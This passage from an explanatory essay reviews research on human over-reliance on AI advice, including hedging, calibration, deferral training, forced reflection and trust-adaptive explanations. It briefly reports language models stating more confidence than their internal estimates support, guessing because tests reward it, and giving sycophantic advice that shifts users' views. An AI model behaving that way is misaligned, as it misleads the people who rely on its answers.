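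*Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) seems to conflict with that result. It tested five models on three sets of questions. Accuracy fell as the subjects became more specialised, but the models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well throughout. Both results can be true, because an assistant that is 30 points too confident about every building answer can still be most confident in the ones most likely to be right. The programmer could then use its confidence to decide which answers to check first, but not whether to trust its judgment over her own.

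Part of the problem comes from how developers train and test models. Standard tests mark answers right or wrong, so guessing scores better than admitting doubt, as Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found in *Relying on the Unreliable* that the people whose preferences developers use to train models are biased against text that expresses uncertainty. Hu and colleagues also cite evidence that models make up more about rare medical conditions, which appear less often in their training data. A model could therefore be weak on subjects that are rare in its training data and still sound no less confident about them.

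*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models' internal activity contains a well-calibrated estimate of their accuracy, but that this estimate is almost unrelated to the confidence they state. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the estimate cut calibration error by a factor of four to seven. If this also works in domains where models are weak, developers could correct much of the overconfidence there without making the answers more accurate.

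### Could honest hedging backfire?

People can also learn from an assistant's hedges how much to trust its unhedged answers. Suppose the assistant is right about code 90% of the time, and hedges on 80% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. Out of 100 answers, 83 will have no hedge, and 81 of those will be right. A programmer who uses the assistant learns that an unhedged answer about code is about 98% likely to be right, compared with 90% if the assistant never hedged.

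She then asks about building, where the assistant is right 60% of the time. If it hedges there as well as it does on code, 87% of its unhedged answers will be right, and she should follow them. If it hedges at random, only 60% of them will be right, but they will look the same as its unhedged answers on code, which are almost always right. The assistant's honesty about code could therefore make its unhedged mistakes about building more persuasive.

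Kim and colleagues warn that expressing uncertainty could increase over-reliance by making a system look more trustworthy than it is. One participant who saw first-person hedges wrote that when the AI seemed confident, "I assumed he was correct most of the time."

Their data show little sign that hedging some answers made the unhedged ones more persuasive, however. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, people who had seen first-person hedges on other questions were right 44% of the time, compared with 33% for those who had seen impersonal hedges and 33% for those who never saw a hedge. If hedging had made unhedged answers more persuasive, both hedging groups should have been right less often than the group that saw no hedges. The hedging groups weren't more confident in the unhedged answers either. The one hint of such an effect is that people who saw impersonal hedges agreed with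 85% of the unhedged answers, compared with 81% for people who saw no hedges.

Kim and colleagues didn't test these differences, and their experiment was unlikely to produce a backfire. The hedges were random and participants saw only four of them, so nobody had a chance to learn that unhedged answers were safer. The questions were also all medical.

None of the studies described here tested whether hedging in one domain makes people more likely to follow unhedged answers in another. A test could give two groups the same answers about code, with honest hedges for only one group. Both groups would then get the same building advice, unhedged and partly wrong. If the group that had seen the hedges followed more of the wrong advice, the honest hedges about code would have increased over-reliance on the building advice.

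## Do feedback, practice and forced reflection help?

In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people learned from a language model's record only when they saw the correct answers. But the programmer came to trust her assistant so much through feedback on code, and she can't learn from that feedback that the assistant is worse at building. She needs feedback on building questions, which rarely comes quickly. A training session could provide it in advance, using questions with known answers.

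### Teaching people when to defer

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, tested such a session with an AI. Participants answered questions about Wikipedia passages on 11 topics, such as music, politics and soccer. The researchers made the AI always right on some topics and always wrong on the rest, so each topic was a domain in the sense used here, although the type of task never changed.

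An algorithm chose nine teaching examples. It assumed that people handle a new question by recalling similar ones, and fall back on their existing habits if they have seen nothing similar. It then picked, one at a time, the examples that should prevent the most mistakes. Each lesson had four steps:

1. The participant answered a question or let the AI answer it, without seeing the AI's answer first.
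2. She saw the correct answer, the AI's answer and whether she should have deferred.
3. She saw two contrasting examples, which marked roughly where the lesson stopped applying, and a list of words typical of the topic.
4. She wrote a rule in her own words, which she could look up later.

Participants then took a 15-question test without feedback. The 50 people who had taken the lessons and the 50 who hadn't both scored 58%, but the second group had an advantage because they could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. Even so, the lessons helped only on questions people answered themselves. On those, people who had taken the lessons scored higher than those who hadn't (68% against 58%), but they scored lower when they let the AI answer (51% against 58%).

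Half of those taught wrote the right rules, such as that the AI was good at one topic or bad at another. Another 14 drew the boundary in the wrong place, for example by writing that the AI was good at "people" when it was good at a narrower group such as musicians. This mistake is a small case of the spillover that the lesson was designed to prevent.

People who wrote accurate rules scored 63% on the test, compared with 54% for those who didn't, though more careful people may have done better at both tasks. They also didn't always follow their rules. When they let the AI answer, they scored only 53%, hardly better than the 47% the AI would have scored on the whole test.

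The nine lessons did not cover two of the topics, which allows a rough test of whether the training transferred. When people left questions to the AI, its answers scored 51% on the topics they had studied and 43% on the other two. Those two topics had too few questions for the difference to be reliable, but nothing suggests that learning where the AI failed on some topics helped people on others.

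### Lessons written by an algorithm

If people misjudge when to rely on an AI, an algorithm could help identify those cases. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, recorded how well people did a task alone and in which cases they chose to use an AI's answer. An algorithm then searched for groups of similar cases in which a different choice would have added the most correct answers.

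A language model described each group. The algorithm looked for cases that the description wrongly covered or wrongly left out, and the language model revised the description to correct them. For example, it narrowed a description of highways at night to uncongested highways at night after the algorithm found a busy city street that the first version hadn't ruled out. Participants then practised on a case from each group, saw the correct answer, and read the description with advice on whether to use the AI. They repeated any lessons they had got wrong.

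In one task, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photos. Those who took the lessons got 82.6% right with the AI's help, compared with 77.2% for those who didn't (p = 0.042). People who took simpler lessons, with feedback but no descriptions, got 80.4% right, which isn't reliably different from either figure. The full lessons also raised the share of answers that people took directly from the AI, from 17% to 26%. So practice improved accuracy here, but this isn't evidence that it reduces over-reliance.

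The other task is closer to the programmer's problem because it covered 14 academic subjects, including five in which the AI (GPT-3.5) was much better than its average and five in which it was much worse. The lessons made no difference on this task, with people getting 74% right with them and 75% without. Some participants had no lessons but saw a recommendation on whether to use the AI beside each question. They got 70%, though that drop may be due to chance (p = 0.10).

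Mozannar and colleagues think the lessons failed partly because the AI was much better than the participants, who got 53% right alone while the AI got 73%. If an AI is better than you even in its worst subjects, learning which those are shouldn't change what you do. The AI's explanations also often expressed uncertainty, which helped participants with or without lessons. All participants had also read a card about the AI's accuracy, so the experiment shows only what lessons add to that card. The results are weak evidence about a subject like building, where the programmer is better than her assistant.

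### Making people think before they accept advice

Practice is meant to teach people about an AI. Cognitive forcing functions, a technique from medicine, instead interrupt people as they decide, so that they think before accepting an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them on 199 Americans recruited online.

Participants saw photos of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A scripted AI failed to identify the right ingredient in a quarter of the photos. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. To force reflection, other designs made people make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it.

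| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's ingredient when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the ingredient, all photos | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Got the whole swap right, all photos | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Forced reflection cut over-reliance on the AI's choice of ingredient by 16 points, about a third of a standard deviation. Over-reliance on the AI's whole swap fell from 30% to 26%, which could be chance. People in the forced-reflection groups still did far worse on these photos than people who had no AI.

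Forcing didn't raise accuracy overall, so people must have lost as much when the AI was right as they gained when it was wrong. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion at once, and 67% with forcing. If people behaved the same way in other domains, forcing would raise their accuracy from 46% to 51% where an AI is right 60% of the time, and lower it from 69% to 65% where an AI is right 95% of the time. The programmer would therefore want forcing for building but not for code. Applying the results to other domains is an extrapolation, because Buçinca and colleagues tested only nutrition.

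People also found the forcing designs more complex, and the people who resisted wrong suggestions best tended to like and trust the system less, which gives companies little reason to add such features. People who enjoy thinking hard benefited more. Forcing raised the share of whole swaps they got right after a wrong suggestion from 2% to 11%. Among the rest, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which wasn't a reliable increase, although both groups got better at finding the ingredient.

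### Why answering first may not be enough

The three forcing designs didn't reliably differ from one another, so the experiment doesn't show how much answering first achieves by itself. It therefore doesn't establish that the programmer should write down her own estimate before she asks.

Most experiments that measure weight on advice already make people answer before they see the advice. Jones and colleagues did this too, but their students still often gave up correct answers once the model had proved reliable. Even more might have done so without answering first, but answering first clearly did little to protect them against an advisor they had learned to trust.

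*AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three interventions meant to force reflection failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy thinking hard.

One plausible reason for the difference is that stopping to think exposes the AI's mistakes more easily in some tasks than in others. Someone who looks again at a photo of dinner may notice the potatoes that the AI missed, but rereading a patient's file may not settle whether he will become violent. *AI Watchdog* also cites five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. If so, forced reflection should help the programmer more with a bug than with a building schedule, even though she needs more help with the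 schedule.

How sure people are of their first answer probably matters too. An analysis of 27 people in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* found that, after accounting for whether either answer was right, each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale went with 42% lower odds of adopting the AI's answer when it differed from theirs. If the programmer's 40 days is little more than a guess, writing it down won't do much to keep her from switching to the AI's estimate.

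Hiding the advice until people ask for it has a similar weakness. In an experiment reported by PsyPost, people solving reasoning puzzles could choose whether to use a chatbot. They used it on more than half of the puzzles and, when they did, followed about 80% of its wrong advice. People who ask may already have decided to rely on the answer.

More structured reflection shows some promise. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study of diabetes prediction, again a single domain, in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. But *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) argues that such prompts may replace people's own habit of reflecting instead of building it. Someone who reflects only when prompted is unprotected when she switches to software without prompts.

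That is only an argument, but AI can help people in the moment without building lasting skill. The MIT Media Lab followed 67 people for a month as they judged news items alone and then discussed them with a chatbot. The chatbot helped them spot false items during the discussion, but they didn't necessarily get better at spotting them alone, and some got worse the more they used the chatbot.

### Changing the help when trust is very high or low

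Forcing everyone to slow down also burdens people who already trust an AI too little. Making an AI seem less human-like has the same drawback, since it lowers everyone's expectations. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) changed the AI's behaviour only when a user's trust was extreme.

The participants each worked through 30 problems. Laypeople answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed invented patients. For each problem, they gave an answer, saw a scripted AI's answer and its stated confidence, answered again, and learned the correct answer. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

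These ratings predicted what people did on the next problem. When a doctor and the AI disagreed and the AI was wrong, doctors with high trust switched to its diagnosis 26% of the time, compared with 8% for those with lower trust. When the AI was right, doctors with low trust rejected its diagnosis 68% of the time, compared with 40% for the other doctors.

When people's trust in the AI was above 8, the AI added a counter-explanation, which gave one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong. When trust was below 5, it added an explanation supporting its answer. When trust was high, counter-explanations reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23%, depending on the task and on how well calibrated the AI was. When trust was low, supporting explanations reduced the rejection of right answers by 13% to 31%. Counter-explanations helped less when people saw them every time, perhaps because people then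 stopped reading them closely. Forcing people to pause for ten seconds when trust was high also reduced over-reliance, although the researchers tried this only on science questions.

The approach also worked with a real language model, a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1, on science questions. When the model disagreed with users and was wrong, those with high trust followed it 42% of the time if it adapted to their trust and 56% of the time if it didn't. Users with low trust rejected 44% of its right answers if it adapted and 65% if it didn't.

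The true effects may differ somewhat, because these figures come only from moments when trust was very high or very low, and the interventions could have changed which people reached those moments. Across all disagreements, the improvements were smaller but appeared in nearly every setting.

Srinivasan and Thomason covered two domains, but with different people in each, so nobody carried trust from one to the other. If the programmer gives her assistant a single rating of 9, which is fair for code, the system will raise doubts about its code as well as its building estimates. Those doubts would be useful for the estimates but a nuisance for the code. The researchers acknowledge that high trust may be fine when an AI is much more accurate than its user. A better trigger would be the gap between her trust and the assistant's accuracy on the subject at hand, but the developer would have to know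 that accuracy, and so would still need a good label for each domain.

The system also needs an estimate of how much the user trusts it. Few people would rate their trust after every answer, and the researchers' best estimates from people's interactions had a correlation of only 0.51 with the ratings. None of their methods was good at detecting very high or very low trust.

### When no correct answer arrives

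The programmer might ask her assistant whether to build the extension at all, or to move closer to her parents instead. Nobody can tell her afterwards which choice was right, because she will see the outcome of only one. Moral and political questions often have no agreed answer. Studies offer little evidence about over-reliance on AI for such questions, partly because, as *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) points out, earlier studies mostly used multiple-choice questions with right and wrong answers.

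AI advice can influence people on such questions anyway. In 2023, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl found that ChatGPT's advice on a moral dilemma was inconsistent but still influenced people's judgments. That version of ChatGPT is no longer in use, and newer ones may be more consistent, but the influence didn't depend on a good record in ethics.

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people decided on a donation after discussing it with a chatbot, after discussing it with another person, or without advice. Participants rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors, but also more sycophantic. Yet donations did not differ between the three groups. People may discount advice about their own values however much they admire the advisor, or the conversations may have raised some donations and lowered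 others, leaving the average unchanged.

People don't seem to accept moral advice blindly. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and others in which people rarely adopted an AI's moral advice if its justification was bad. It also cites work in which sycophantic advice changed how people felt about their relationships, so users may be less critical of reasons that flatter them. Assistants also rarely give obviously bad justifications. People who can't check the advice in a particular domain then have little basis for judging it, as *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes.

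None of these studies tested whether people can practise on questions that have answers and then apply what they learn to questions that don't, and there is reason to doubt it. In the Wikipedia experiment, the most useful lessons were about particular topics and showed no sign of helping with the others. Practice might even do harm. If the programmer tests her assistant on 20 questions about building regulations and it gets 19 right, she may trust it more about moving house. Her questions about moving house have no answers to check against, so no later feedback will correct her.

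A test could use the format of *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), in which people compare three AI advisors' replies to eight dilemmas and then choose which advisor, if any, should help with new tasks. Half the participants would first practise on factual questions and see the advisors' mistakes. Researchers couldn't score the choices as right or wrong, but they could see whether practice made people more selective or just more trusting.

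Some advice that seems impossible to check can be partly checked. The programmer can't yet know how long her extension will take, but she could give the assistant the details of ten extensions her neighbours have had built, leave out the durations, and compare its estimates with the actual times. Under the updating rule from earlier sections, ten checked answers would remove more than half of any trust carried over from coding.

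Nothing comparable exists for a moral question. She can check the facts that an argument depends on, and she can ask again with the irrelevant details changed. If the assistant then reverses its recommendation, she learns that its first answer deserved little weight, but getting the same recommendation again shows only that the assistant is consistent.
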